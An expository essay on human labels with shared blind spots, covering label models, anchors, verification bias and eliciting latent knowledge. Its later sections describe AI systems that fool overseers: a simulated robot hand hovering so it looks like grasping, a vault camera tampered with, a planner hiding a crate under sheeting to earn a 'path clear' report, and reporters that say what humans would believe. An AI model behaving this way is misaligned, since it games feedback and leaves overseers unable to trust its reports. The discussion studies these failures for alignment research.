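Kruskal's condition confirms that three informed labelers are necessary. The model now has three classes (visible obstacle, hidden obstacle and empty floor), so the ranks of three independent groups of labelers must add up to at least 8. A group without an informed labeler responds identically to hidden obstacles and empty floor, so its rank is 1. The other two groups can each have a rank of at most 3, so the total is at most 7. Five labelers can reach 8 if two informed labelers each pair with an ordinary one and the third forms a group alone, provided the third catches hidden obstacles less often than visible ones.

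The independence assumption is restrictive. If all three informed labelers rely on the same second sensor, a fault in that sensor will mislead all of them, and the model will treat their agreement as strong evidence.

The new class also has to be interpreted. It consists of frames that most labelers call empty and three labelers mark about half the time. Those three may be seeing sheeting that the others miss, or they may be reacting to a kind of glare that doesn't affect the others. Both explanations would produce the same labels, and both are consistent with the usual assumption that most labelers beat chance. Taking the strongest factor as the truth would be a mistake, because how a frame looks accounts for more than ten times as much of the covariance between informed labelers as the hidden obstacles do. A few anchors from the new class would show which explanation is right.

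### Asking what other people will say

Another way to find an informed minority is to ask an extra question. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Their method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. Suppose 70% say yes and on average predict that 80% will, while 30% say no and on average predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction across everyone is 77% for yes and 23% for no. "No" wins because it gets 30% of the votes,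 more than the predicted 23%.

In the ideal case, the rule can be justified as follows. Let *s*₁ be the share of people who would say yes if the statement were true and *s*₀ the share if it were false, with *s*₁ larger. Someone who knows both shares but is unsure of the answer will predict a number between them. If the statement is false, the actual share is *s*₀, which is below the prediction of anyone who is unsure. So fewer people say yes than predicted, and more say no.

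Unlike the label models, this method works on a single question and doesn't require the correct answer to be popular, but the truth does have to influence someone's vote. If nobody can detect the sheeting, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are equal, and the correct answer gets no more votes than labelers predict. In the warehouse, 5% of labelers will mark a hidden obstacle by accident, and labelers would also predict 5%.

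Now suppose three of the 20 labelers can read the second sensor. On a hidden obstacle, about 18% of the panel will say "obstacle", although most would predict 5 or 6%. The rule will catch nearly all 40 hidden obstacles. But it will also flag about 210 empty frames (26%), because two or more accidental marks out of 20 are enough to exceed the prediction. The guarantee applies to crowds large enough for slips to average out, but labeling projects often collect five or fewer labels per image.

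Labelers must also make sensible predictions, which is an unusual extra task for someone drawing boxes around cars. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a related method for language models that uses statistics on how one model answers when another gives a particular answer, instead of asking for predictions. Its guarantees again assume that the models err independently given the truth, and shared blind spots violate that assumption.

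### Modelling what people believe

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model what raters believe an AI system is doing, in order to learn what people value from their ratings. In one example, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, but people gave it good ratings because it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and this rewarded hovering. If you know that the rater believed the hand was holding the ball, you can credit the rating to grasping instead.

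The mathematics separates what happened from what the rater believes happened. Features are properties that people care about, such as "the ball is in the hand". For each behaviour ξ, the vector λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present. For each observation *o*, such as a video, ε(*o*) lists how strongly the rater believes it is present. If *R* lists how much the rater likes each feature, then

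value of the behaviour = λ(ξ) · *R*, and rating = ε(*o*) · *R*.

Ordinary training treats the rating as the value of the behaviour. Lang and Forré instead use the known beliefs ε to work out *R* from the ratings, then use *R* and the true features λ to calculate the value.

This can leave an ambiguity. Suppose there are two features, grasping and hovering, and the rater sees only videos in which hovering looks like grasping. You can learn from the ratings how much the rater likes grasping, but nothing about hovering, because the rater never believes that it is happening. In general, you can add to *R* any vector that gives zero when multiplied by every belief ε(*o*), and the ratings stay the same. The ambiguity consists of all the changes that such vectors make to the value of real behaviour.

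Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if this ambiguity is zero. A model is complete whenever every true list of features λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of lists that the rater believes for some observation. In the robot example, adding a video from the side would meet this condition, because the rater would recognise the hovering and rate it. The rater can still be wrong about the first video, as long as the observations together make the rater think about every relevant feature.

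Their paper is theoretical. Writing down someone's beliefs about every video is unrealistic, so they show that a less exact model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They tentatively suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that people's concepts are linear functions of those representations.

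Lang and Forré treat the true features and the person's beliefs as known and infer what the person values. In perception labeling, the goal is known, because the instructions ask for obstacles, and the true state has to be inferred. Their theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether there is sheeting on the floor. But the idea of attributing feedback to the belief behind it still applies. When someone who sees only the camera picture labels a scene "empty", the label means that no obstacle was visible, and a training procedure can use it that way.

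Doing this consistently removes a lot of information. On the 840 frames that look empty, a labeler would respond the same way with or without hidden sheeting, so the training loss no longer depends on the classifier's output for those frames. If whatever looks like an obstacle is one, a classifier that reports an obstacle on every frame would fit the labels as well as the correct one. Lang and Forré describe the same kind of ambiguity.

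More specific knowledge makes the approach more useful. Suppose the team knows that sheeting disappears only on bare grey concrete, which appears in 300 of the 840 frames. It can ignore the labels on those 300 and keep the other 540 as examples of empty floor. The network can learn from the remaining frames how the second sensor responds to obstacles, and may apply this to the grey floor. That would be better than training it to classify the hidden obstacles as empty floor. But depending on the network and the data, it might learn to rely on the camera alone and fail to generalise correctly.

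### When the model of the error is wrong

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes a general problem with hidden variables that can affect all these methods. A model is misspecified if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Such a model may still predict the data well, but its hidden variables need not mean what their names suggest. Steinhardt writes that calling a variable "the utility function" "does not make it so", and the same applies to a factor called "quality" or a latent class called "obstacle".

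In one of his examples, an economist infers how much each customer likes each drink from what they buy, but has no record of the weather. Customers who want cold drinks on warm days will seem inconsistent. The economist may attribute the pattern to another variable that varies with temperature, or conclude that customers barely prefer one drink to another. More data won't fix either mistake. Predictions may stay just as accurate until something changes, such as the shop moving to a colder city.

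A reader replied to Steinhardt that the underlying problem is the data, which may be plentiful but not rich enough to identify the hidden variable. The warehouse example supports both views. Dawid–Skene returns 160 so confidently because it is misspecified as a model of obstacles. But the correct model, with visible obstacles, hidden obstacles and empty floor, couldn't recover the number 200 from those labels either. It would return a range that reflects the uncertainty.

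Another reader argued that a sufficiently capable learner would consider many models and drop those that don't fit, as anyone would stop fitting a straight line to an obvious curve. This argument holds when the misfit shows up in the data, as it did for correlated language models. But a complete blind spot produces no misfit, so even a better learner would have no reason to look further.

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by whether it predicts well in many different situations, including ones nobody has tried. In the warehouse, the team could move the lights so the sheeting casts a shadow. If "obstacle" labels on some frames jumped from 5% to 95%, the original latent class could not have been the true state. Steinhardt acknowledges that it is unclear how to train for situations nobody has observed, and one commenter doubted that the proposal avoids misspecification at all.

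A natural alternative is to learn people's biases from data along with whatever they are trying to report or achieve. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The same actions are consistent with a person who pursues a goal rationally, a person who pursues the opposite goal and always chooses badly, and a person whose actions have nothing to do with any goal. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably help, because the last two explanations can be about as simple as the first. Similarly, labelers may be accurate, may reliably say the opposite of the truth, or may give labels that have nothing to do with it. Chen and colleagues used this last possibility to show that any frequency fits.

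Rohin Shah, who introduced Steinhardt's post for a series on learning human values, accepted that biases can't simply be learned alongside goals. But he pointed out that even a crude model of human biases should do better than assuming people never err, and that developers can improve it as they notice failures. The argument is also weaker for perception. Labelers have instructions and usually try to follow them, which rules out the perverse explanations, though not the shared blind spots. And someone can walk over to a stretch of floor and check whether there is sheeting on it, but nobody can check a person's values that directly.

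## Evidence from outside the labelers' beliefs

If someone walks over to a stretch of warehouse floor and finds sheeting there, they learn the true state without relying on the camera image. The team can then use the camera frame of that stretch as an anchor, a case whose true state they know from a source other than the labelers' beliefs.

Good anchors have errors that are independent of the labelers' errors, so an anchor is no more likely to be wrong on frames the labelers get wrong. They also include cases where the labelers' beliefs are false, because checking well-lit pallets, however many, does not show whether the labelers are right about grey sheeting.

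Independence can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the team can consult either a panel of experts, who study the same pictures and make no slips, or a cheap sensor. The panel is right on 96% of all frames. The sensor is right on only 90%, but its errors have nothing to do with how the floor looks. On the 840 frames that look empty, the panel reports no obstacles. The sensor reports 116, made up of 36 of the 40 hidden obstacles and 80 false alarms. If a share *h* of these frames contains an obstacle, the sensor should report one on

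0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*)

of them. Setting this equal to 116/840 gives *h* = 4.8%, or 40 frames. Most of the sensor's individual reports are wrong, but a team that knows its error rate can still recover the number of hidden obstacles, which the more accurate panel can't provide.

### Biopsies and later diagnoses

Biopsies are the standard reference for medical images, and they revealed the cancers that the radiologists in Raykar and colleagues' study had jointly rated benign. Subtil and colleagues point out that almost all tests can err, even biopsies and autopsies. But when a pathologist misreads a tissue sample, the reason is usually unrelated to how the scan looked. The bigger problem is that doctors rarely biopsy tissue that looks healthy.

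Waiting can provide outside evidence even when nobody suspected disease at the time of the scan. Mayo Clinic researchers used later diagnoses to develop REDMOD, a model that looks for early signs of pancreatic cancer in the texture of the pancreas on CT scans. Radiologists had originally read all the scans as normal, so training on their readings would have meant labeling every scan healthy. But some of the patients were later diagnosed with cancer. REDMOD identified 73% of these cancers, at a median of about 16 months before diagnosis. That is nearly double the rate of specialists who reviewed the same scans without it.

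HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports, however, that only 156 patients in the training set and 63 in the test set had a later diagnosis. With 63 patients, the margin of error on a rate of 73% is about 11 percentage points. About one test patient in eight had cancer, far more than in ordinary practice. BMJ Group (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they still need to validate the model prospectively. A later diagnosis also doesn't prove that the cancer was already there on the day of the scan.

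Outcomes can also depend on factors other than the state of interest. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that models predicting knee surgery had a median AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for models predicting structural damage. But whether someone has surgery depends partly on access to care. A surgery model may therefore score well partly because it predicts who can get an operation, which doesn't help a doctor assess knee damage.

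### Later frames and further sensors

In a driving recording, later frames often show objects that were hidden in earlier ones. Fog may conceal a parked car at 80 metres that is obvious at 20 metres a few seconds later. If the recording vehicle has tracked its own movement, software can calculate where the parked car was in the earlier frame and add a box there. Many of the unlabeled vehicles reported in DinoRADE were parked or oncoming, and a recording vehicle usually gets closer to both.

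This works less well for a moving vehicle, because the software has to reconstruct its path. A car that turns off before it emerges from the fog never becomes an anchor. If the camera stays blocked for the whole recording, later pictures don't help either.

Another sensor can fill some of these gaps if it works where the original one fails. The RADIATE labelers used camera pictures to interpret radar, which helps in clear weather but not in fog too thick for the camera to work. A radar detector trained on such labels would have few examples from the conditions where radar is most useful.

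In medicine, a more expensive scan may give the better view. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) used a network to infer cartilage and meniscal damage from ordinary X-rays in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, with MRI as the standard for whether the damage was there. X-rays don't show cartilage directly, so a radiologist labeling from X-rays alone would have to guess. MRI scans also need interpretation, but mistakes in reading them are less likely to coincide with mistakes in reading the X-rays.

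### Planted objects and simulated scenes

An experimenter who plants an object knows the true state in advance and can check people's reports against it. In one such test, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report a planted gorilla. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

The warehouse team could lay grey sheeting at 100 randomly chosen spots and record a frame of each. If labelers mark an obstacle in 5 of those frames and also in 5% of frames of bare floor, they can't tell the sheeting from the floor. This test measures how well labelers detect sheeting, but not how often sheeting lies on the floor in normal operation. It also covers only the kinds of obstacle that someone thought to plant.

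Simulation makes such tests easy to run, because a program that draws a scene also has an exact list of its contents. Islam and colleagues did a simple version of this with corrupted photographs, since they knew what each picture showed before they degraded it. A simulated warehouse could supply any number of hidden obstacles, along with readings from a simulated second sensor. But those readings depend on the programmers' assumptions. If real sheeting reflects less of the sensor's signal than the program assumes, a network may learn to detect simulated sheeting but miss real sheeting.

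### Learning from patients' pain

Sometimes a non-expert can report the relevant state better than an expert can. Patients, for example, know whether their knees hurt, which radiologists can't see on an X-ray. Radiologists grade arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations, and these grades explain little of why some groups of patients report more pain than others.

In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores from about 25,000 knee X-rays, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Comparing patients with the same grade from radiologists reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same score from the network reduced it to 6.1, so the grades accounted for 9% of the disparity and the network's scores for 43%. The X-rays apparently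 contained signs of painful damage that the grades left out.

Pain is a noisy training target, since stress or a bad night's sleep can make a knee hurt more. But a network given only the X-ray can't predict the effect of a bad night, so such errors tend to average out in training. An influence that shows on the X-ray would be a problem. Body weight, for example, might be visible in the image and affect pain for other reasons. The researchers found no evidence that the network relied on weight, race or the hospital where the X-ray was taken, though they couldn't identify the features it used. Besides pain, the network learned to predict 19 radiological features, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

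The results also depended on who was in the training data. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial disparity as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. Even the full network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, so it is much better evidence about differences between groups than about any one patient.

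### From anchors to bounds

Anchors can also bound the share of unchecked frames that contain obstacles. Chen and colleagues showed that labels alone do not constrain this share at all, and they derive bounds on it from minimum accuracies that anchors can supply.

Let *θ* be the true share of frames with an obstacle and *w* the share that a labeler marks "obstacle". Suppose anchors show that the labeler detects at least a share *a* of obstacles and correctly clears at least a share *b* of empty frames. The detected obstacles alone make up at least *aθ* of all frames, so

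*w* ≥ *aθ*.

At the other extreme, the labeler marks every obstacle and raises as many false alarms as *b* allows, so

*w* ≤ *θ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *θ*).

Solving both for *θ* gives

(*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ *θ* ≤ *w*/*a*.

A warehouse labeler marks an obstacle in 19.4% of frames. If this labeler detects at least 70% of obstacles and correctly marks at least 90% of empty floors as empty, the true share of frames with obstacles lies between 0.094/0.9 = 10.4% and 0.194/0.7 = 27.7%, or between 104 and 277 frames in 1,000. The range is wide, but it includes the correct count of 200, and we can calculate it without assuming anything about how labelers' mistakes are related.

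The minimums come from checking a random sample. For example, if the labeler detects 116 of 150 randomly chosen obstacles, the team can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 70%. Chen and colleagues recommend using separate samples to measure the labeler's accuracy and to count how often the labeler says "obstacle".

The researchers tried the bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 marked 56.2% as toxic, and its measured accuracy gave a range of 49.7% to 70.7% for the toxic share. Replacing the measured accuracy with cautious lower limits widened the range to 46.8–74.4%. Here the researchers used the same 1,000 responses for both steps. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, which were less accurate, didn't narrow the range.

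All three models missed the same 14.2% of the responses that the experts judged toxic, compared with about 4.5% expected from their individual miss rates if their errors were independent. The experts' judgments are still human beliefs, and treating them as the truth is reasonable for toxicity but would not be for hidden obstacles.

### How many frames to check

Random checks of the frames that look safe can expose a blind spot directly. If a share *r* of these frames contains a hidden obstacle, *n* random checks find at least one with probability

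1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

When five labelers all call a warehouse frame empty, the chance that it contains an obstacle is 4.8%. The team then needs to check 62 such frames for a 95% chance of finding an obstacle. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 4.7%, but that is far too high for a robot that may cross only when the risk is under 1 in 1,000. Showing that the risk is that low, with the same confidence, would take 2,995 checks without finding an obstacle. For a risk under 1 in 100,000, it would take about 300,000.

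Checking the frames that labelers disagree on is a common way to save money, but it works poorly here.

| "Obstacle" labels out of five | Frames | Hidden obstacles among them | Share with a hidden obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 31 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 171 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 124 | 0 | 0% |

Checking only the frames where two or three of the five labelers chose "obstacle" finds about one hidden obstacle. Labelers cast single votes for "obstacle" by accident, so checking a frame that all five call empty is as likely to reveal a hidden obstacle as checking a frame with one such vote.

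Suppose the team checks 50 of the 1,000 frames at random and finds eight visible obstacles, two hidden ones and 40 empty floors, which is what it should expect on average. If it fixes these 50 answers in Dawid–Skene and lets EM estimate the rest, the estimated number of obstacles rises only from 160 to 162. This is because the model treats the two hidden obstacles as ones that all the labelers happened to miss, and still classifies the unchecked hidden obstacles as empty floor. The team can get a better estimate directly from the random sample. Two of the 42 checked frames that looked empty had an obstacle, and the same proportion of all 840 such frames gives 40 hidden obstacles. An estimate based on two discoveries is very uncertain, but its errors average out as the sample grows, unlike the error in Dawid–Skene's estimate.

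Two hidden obstacles are probably too few to train a perception model. The team can find more by checking frames where the second sensor's readings are unusual. This is a good way to collect examples, but counting hidden obstacles only in those frames gives a misleading estimate of how common they are.

### Anchors chosen on suspicion

Verification bias arises when the chance of checking a case depends on what the labelers said about it, as it usually does with biopsies.

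Suppose the warehouse team checks every frame that one labeler marks "obstacle" and a random tenth of the others. Of the 194 marked frames, 154 have an obstacle. Of the 806 unmarked frames, 46 have one, and by checking about 81 of these frames the team finds 4.6 obstacles on average. In the checked frames alone, the labeler seems to have detected 154 of 158.6 obstacles, or 97%, but the true rate is 154 of 200, or 77%.

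Because the team knows how it chose the frames, it can correct the error. Each checked frame from the unmarked group represents ten, so the 4.6 missed obstacles count as 46, and the estimate becomes 154 out of 200, or 77%. With so few missed obstacles found, the corrected figure could easily be anywhere from 70% to 86%. If the team had checked no unmarked frames, the apparent detection rate would have been 100% and no weighting could have corrected it. There is also no reliable correction when inspectors choose frames on hunches that nobody recorded.

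Medical researchers use a related method called discrepant analysis, in which they compare a new test with an existing one, accept the result when the two agree, and use a third test only when they disagree. Subtil and colleagues note that statisticians have strongly criticised this method because the new test helps determine the reference results used to judge it. In one of their examples, one person in ten has the disease. The new test detects 90% of cases and clears 90% of healthy people, while the other two tests each detect 60% of cases and clear 95% of healthy people. If the tests err independently, their formulas imply that discrepant analysis would report a detection rate of 94% for the new test, rather than 90%.

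That is only a small overestimate. Using the existing test alone as the answer key would have given 56%, a much worse estimate. But the method never checks cases that both tests get wrong. For a perception model trained on the labelers' answers, those cases would include most of the hidden obstacles.

### Anchors from easy cases

Labeling projects often test workers with questions whose answers are already clear. These questions catch careless workers, but they leave out the cases needed to detect a blind spot the workers share.

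Suppose the team measures a warehouse labeler's accuracy only on clearly visible obstacles and well-lit empty floors. It finds a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since the labeler marks 19.4% of all frames, the team calculates the true share as

(0.194 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 16%.

This is the same wrong answer that Dawid–Skene gives, and the team may now trust it more because known cases seem to support it. On a random sample of obstacles, the detection rate would be 77%, and the same formula would give 0.144/0.72 = 20%. Every anchor in the easy set is correct, so checking the anchors would not reveal the problem. The team would have to ask how the anchors were chosen.

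### Anchors that share the labelers' errors

An imperfect anchor can make labelers look either worse or better than they are. In the earlier example from Subtil and colleagues, suppose the existing test is the answer key. If the two tests err independently, the new test appears to detect only 56% of cases when it actually detects 90%, because nearly half of the existing test's positive results are false alarms, which the new test usually doesn't repeat. If the new test repeats all of those false alarms, its apparent detection rate rises to 94%. The existing test is equally accurate in both situations, so knowing its accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

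Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proposes a way to measure how much of the labelers' shared error an anchor contains. CARE uses human ratings as anchors without checking them for this error. Sunkavalli's method needs at least two labelers and two sets of anchors, all scoring the same items numerically. Each labeler's score is the sum of the true quality, an error that all labelers share, and an individual error. Each anchor's score is the sum of the true quality, an individual error, and a fraction λ of the shared error, where λ = 0 for a clean anchor.

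Let *T* be the variance of the true quality and *C* the variance of the shared error. If all these components are independent, the model predicts the following covariances:

- between two labelers, *K* = *T* + *C*
- between a labeler and anchor 1, *M*₁ = *T* + λ₁*C*
- between a labeler and anchor 2, *M*₂ = *T* + λ₂*C*
- between the two anchors, *P* = *T* + λ₁λ₂*C*

Subtracting *T* from each leaves *C*, λ₁*C*, λ₂*C* and λ₁λ₂*C*. The product of the first and last equals the product of the middle two, so

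(*K* − *T*)(*P* − *T*) = (*M*₁ − *T*)(*M*₂ − *T*).

The *T*² terms cancel, which gives

*T* = (*KP* − *M*₁*M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂).

For example, if *K* = 1.5, *M*₁ = 1.1, *M*₂ = 1.3 and *P* = 1.06, then *T* = 0.16/0.16 = 1. This gives *C* = 0.5, λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.6, so neither anchor is clean. The formula fails if either λ is 1, because that anchor contains the whole shared error and is in effect another labeler.

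Assuming that one anchor is clean can hide a problem with the other. In simulations, Sunkavalli set the correlation between the second anchor's error and the labelers' shared error to 0.5. An estimator that assumed the first anchor was clean recovered this correlation when the assumption was true. When the first anchor's error had a correlation of 0.6 with the labelers' shared error, the estimator incorrectly classed the second anchor as clean.

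The new method requires that labelers share only one error, and that this error and the true quality each affect all labelers equally. If language models from the same family share further errors, users can account for this by comparing only models from different families. The method can't account for an additional error common to the whole panel, such as one caused by a shared prompt, and Sunkavalli advises against using it on panels with a common prompt template.

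A preliminary test can detect some violations of the method's conditions. Sunkavalli tried two real panels, three people rating 431 stories and six language models scoring 499 answers, and both failed the test. For the language models, Sunkavalli constructed anchors with known error correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Applying the formula despite the failed test gave 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. The method works in simulation, but no real panel has yet met its conditions.

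It also doesn't suit the warehouse labels. Sunkavalli shows that no number of anchors can determine the correlations when all scores are ordinal, meaning that they only place items in ordered categories, as yes-or-no labels do.

Even with continuous scores, the method can't detect an error that affects every labeler and every anchor equally, because it treats the error as part of the true quality. If the team made both sets of anchors from the camera pictures, the hidden sheeting would cause the same error in the anchors as in the labelers' scores. To rule this out, the team has to know how it obtained each anchor, for example whether an inspector went to the spot or only looked at the picture again.

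## Perception modules that report what a person would believe

The warehouse perception model receives the second sensor's readings, so its internal state could register the grey sheeting even while training on labels teaches it to output "empty floor". In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report such information when the people training it can't check the answer. Researchers now call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

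### The vault and the camera

In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and people can see the room only through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

Some actions stop a thief, while others let the thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predictor's forecast videos can look identical in all of these cases. But to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to represent the fake or the tampering somewhere in its computation.

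To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases.

A direct translator answers a question using the predictor's representation of the room. If the predictor tracks what is at every position, the translator checks whether any position inside the vault contains the diamond. A human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the diamond has been swapped for a fake that looks identical on video, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, while the human simulator answers "yes".

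| Warehouse frames | True state | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | obstacle | obstacle | obstacle |
| 40 | obstacle | obstacle | empty floor |
| 800 | empty floor | empty floor | empty floor |

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes a "human simulator" as a reporter that does its own reasoning, much as a person would, and ignores what the predictor has already worked out. Such a reporter need not want to please people, although the name suggests that it does. A warehouse network that recognises obstacles from the camera alone and ignores the second sensor behaves this way, even if nothing in it represents a person.

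### When a planner relies on the report

A robot's planner often works with statements such as "path clear" rather than with images, and the perception module supplies those statements. The planner may use a world model written as code, a program that lists the objects in the warehouse and states how each action changes them. Such a program makes it possible to prove things about a plan. For a route through the floor cells *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, an engineer might prove

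clear(*c*₁) ∧ … ∧ clear(*c*ₙ) ⇒ no collision.

This proves only the implication. The facts on its left side come from the perception module, and if the module is a human simulator, clear(*c*) means that cell *c* looks clear to a person. The theorem then guarantees safety only if everything in the warehouse is as it looks. Of the 840 frames that look empty, 40 contain a hidden obstacle. If a route crosses ten stretches of floor that look empty, and the hidden obstacles are scattered at random, there is a 39% chance that at least one obstacle is in the way.

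An engineer could allow for mistakes by proving a weaker theorem. If each cell on a ten-cell route has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly reported clear, the risk of a collision is at most 1%. But that error rate has to be estimated from anchors, since an estimate from a label model would leave out the blind spot. It also has to hold for the cells the planner selects, which may differ from the cells the team tested.

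Selection matters most when the robot can change the scene. Suppose a robot told to clear a crate from an aisle can either carry it away or flatten it and cover the remains with grey sheeting. A human simulator reports "path clear" in both cases, so a planner searching for the quickest way to get that report will choose the sheeting if it takes less time. As in the vault problem, this requires no intention to deceive. A planner that only chooses routes can't create hidden obstacles, but most of the obstacles it fails to avoid will still be hidden.

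A coded world model can catch some false reports. If its rules say that objects stay put unless something moves them, a report that an obstacle disappeared when a lamp was switched off contradicts those rules. Christiano and colleagues consider training reporters with a penalty for such inconsistencies. They expect the penalty to make human simulation harder, but a reporter might also learn to keep its false answers consistent. Sheeting that nobody can see under any light produces no contradiction to detect.

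### What an error model could fix

The case for label models starts from the fact that systematic errors in the labels favor a human simulator, a model that predicts human answers. The discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that if people's mistakes are predictable, such a model can achieve a lower loss than one that answers honestly.

To measure the reward in the warehouse example, assume both reporters allow for a 5% slip rate. On a hidden obstacle, the direct translator predicts an "obstacle" label with 95% probability and the human simulator with 5%. Their average losses are 2.85 and 0.20 nats. The difference of 2.65 nats is about 3.8 bits per label, so with one label on each of the 40 hidden frames, the human simulator's total loss is 153 bits lower.

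Bits can also express a training procedure's initial preference between two solutions. A preference of *k* bits makes one solution 2ᵏ times as probable as the other before any labels arrive. A 1,000-bit initial preference for the direct translator would be canceled by 262 labels on hidden obstacles, and a million warehouse frames would contain 40,000 hidden obstacles. Real networks don't follow this accounting exactly, but the labels push them in the same direction. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano warns that if mistakes keep arriving and nobody corrects for them, training will converge to predicting human answers no matter how good the initial preference is.

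An error model can remove this reward. Suppose it includes that labelers say "obstacle" on only 5% of frames with grey sheeting on grey concrete. The direct translator can then report the sheeting, and the error model turns that report into a 5% chance of an "obstacle" label. The loss is 0.20, the same as the human simulator's, and no labels need to be corrected.

This works only if the error model correctly links the true state to the label. The team can't learn that link from the labels, because the likelihood favours the belief that labelers share. They would need anchors, or a model of what people believe when they see a given picture.

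### Learning the reporter and the error model together

If the team learns both the reporter and the error model from the labels, training can produce a simpler division in which the reporter outputs what the labelers believe and the error model accounts for the 5% of slips. This division fits the labels as well as the correct one and needs no special rule for sheeting. The problem is worse if the error model can vary freely with the picture, because it can then predict the labels by itself and leave the reporter unconstrained.

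Christiano's proposal comes close to a joint model of this kind. A network has two output heads that share one model of the world. The honest head gives the real answer to a question, and the human-answer head gives the answer a person would give. In his illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits to specify, the honest head 10,000 and the human-answer head 1,000. The human-answer head takes fewer bits because the world model already describes people and how they use words, so a preference for simplicity would select that head alone.

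The proposal tries to make the honest head pay for itself. The developers collect questions that they believe people answered correctly, and require the two heads to agree on them. Very few possible descriptions of people would give correct answers across a varied set of questions, so the requirement helps to specify the part of the world model that describes people. In the illustration this saves 10,000 bits. The two heads together then cost

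10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits

beyond the world model, which is what the human-answer head costs alone.

At best, then, the method produces a tie. Christiano acknowledges that the heads can also agree because one has become a copy of the other, which limits what the method can save. To break the tie, he adds a more careful labeling process that catches some of the ordinary labelers' mistakes, and trains the honest head on the careful labels. The main rival is now a head that predicts the careful labelers, which needs 1,000 more bits under assumptions he calls "somewhat-heroic". At the warehouse's rate of 3.8 bits per label, 262 mistakes by the careful labelers would erase that advantage. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after further work with Christiano, describes many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

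### Perfect labels still leave a tie

If the 40 hidden frames are removed from the training set and the labelers make no mistakes on the other 960, both reporters answer every training question correctly. An error model then finds no errors, so it gives no reason to prefer either reporter. The reporters differ only on hidden obstacles, which will appear after deployment.

Bringing in a better observer of the same pictures doesn't help. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes the answer of an idealised person as

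HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*)).

Here *q* is the question, *ω* is what the person observes, *s* is a possible state of the world, and *O*(*s*) is what that state would look like. The person considers every state that would look like *ω*, works out how probable each one is, and answers accordingly. For an empty-looking warehouse frame, the ideal answer is a 4.8% chance of an obstacle, whether or not there is sheeting on the floor. The reasoning is correct, but the answer is a belief based on the camera picture.

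The reporter that training finds therefore depends on the learning bias, which is training's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues looked for a bias that would always favour the direct translator, and tried to construct a counterexample to each candidate.

Favouring simplicity could help select a translator over a human simulator, but less so as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only rules for converting the predictor's concepts into human ones. Those rules get longer as the concepts diverge. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in their example see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms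 of objects that move and collide. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while a human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, so the human simulator is simpler if the patterns are large enough.

Favouring fast computation is more likely to work. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a translator can reuse the result, while a human simulator has to infer it again from the video. This approach fails if the human reasoning takes little computation to simulate, but Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that a demanding enough training set would give the translator a lasting advantage.

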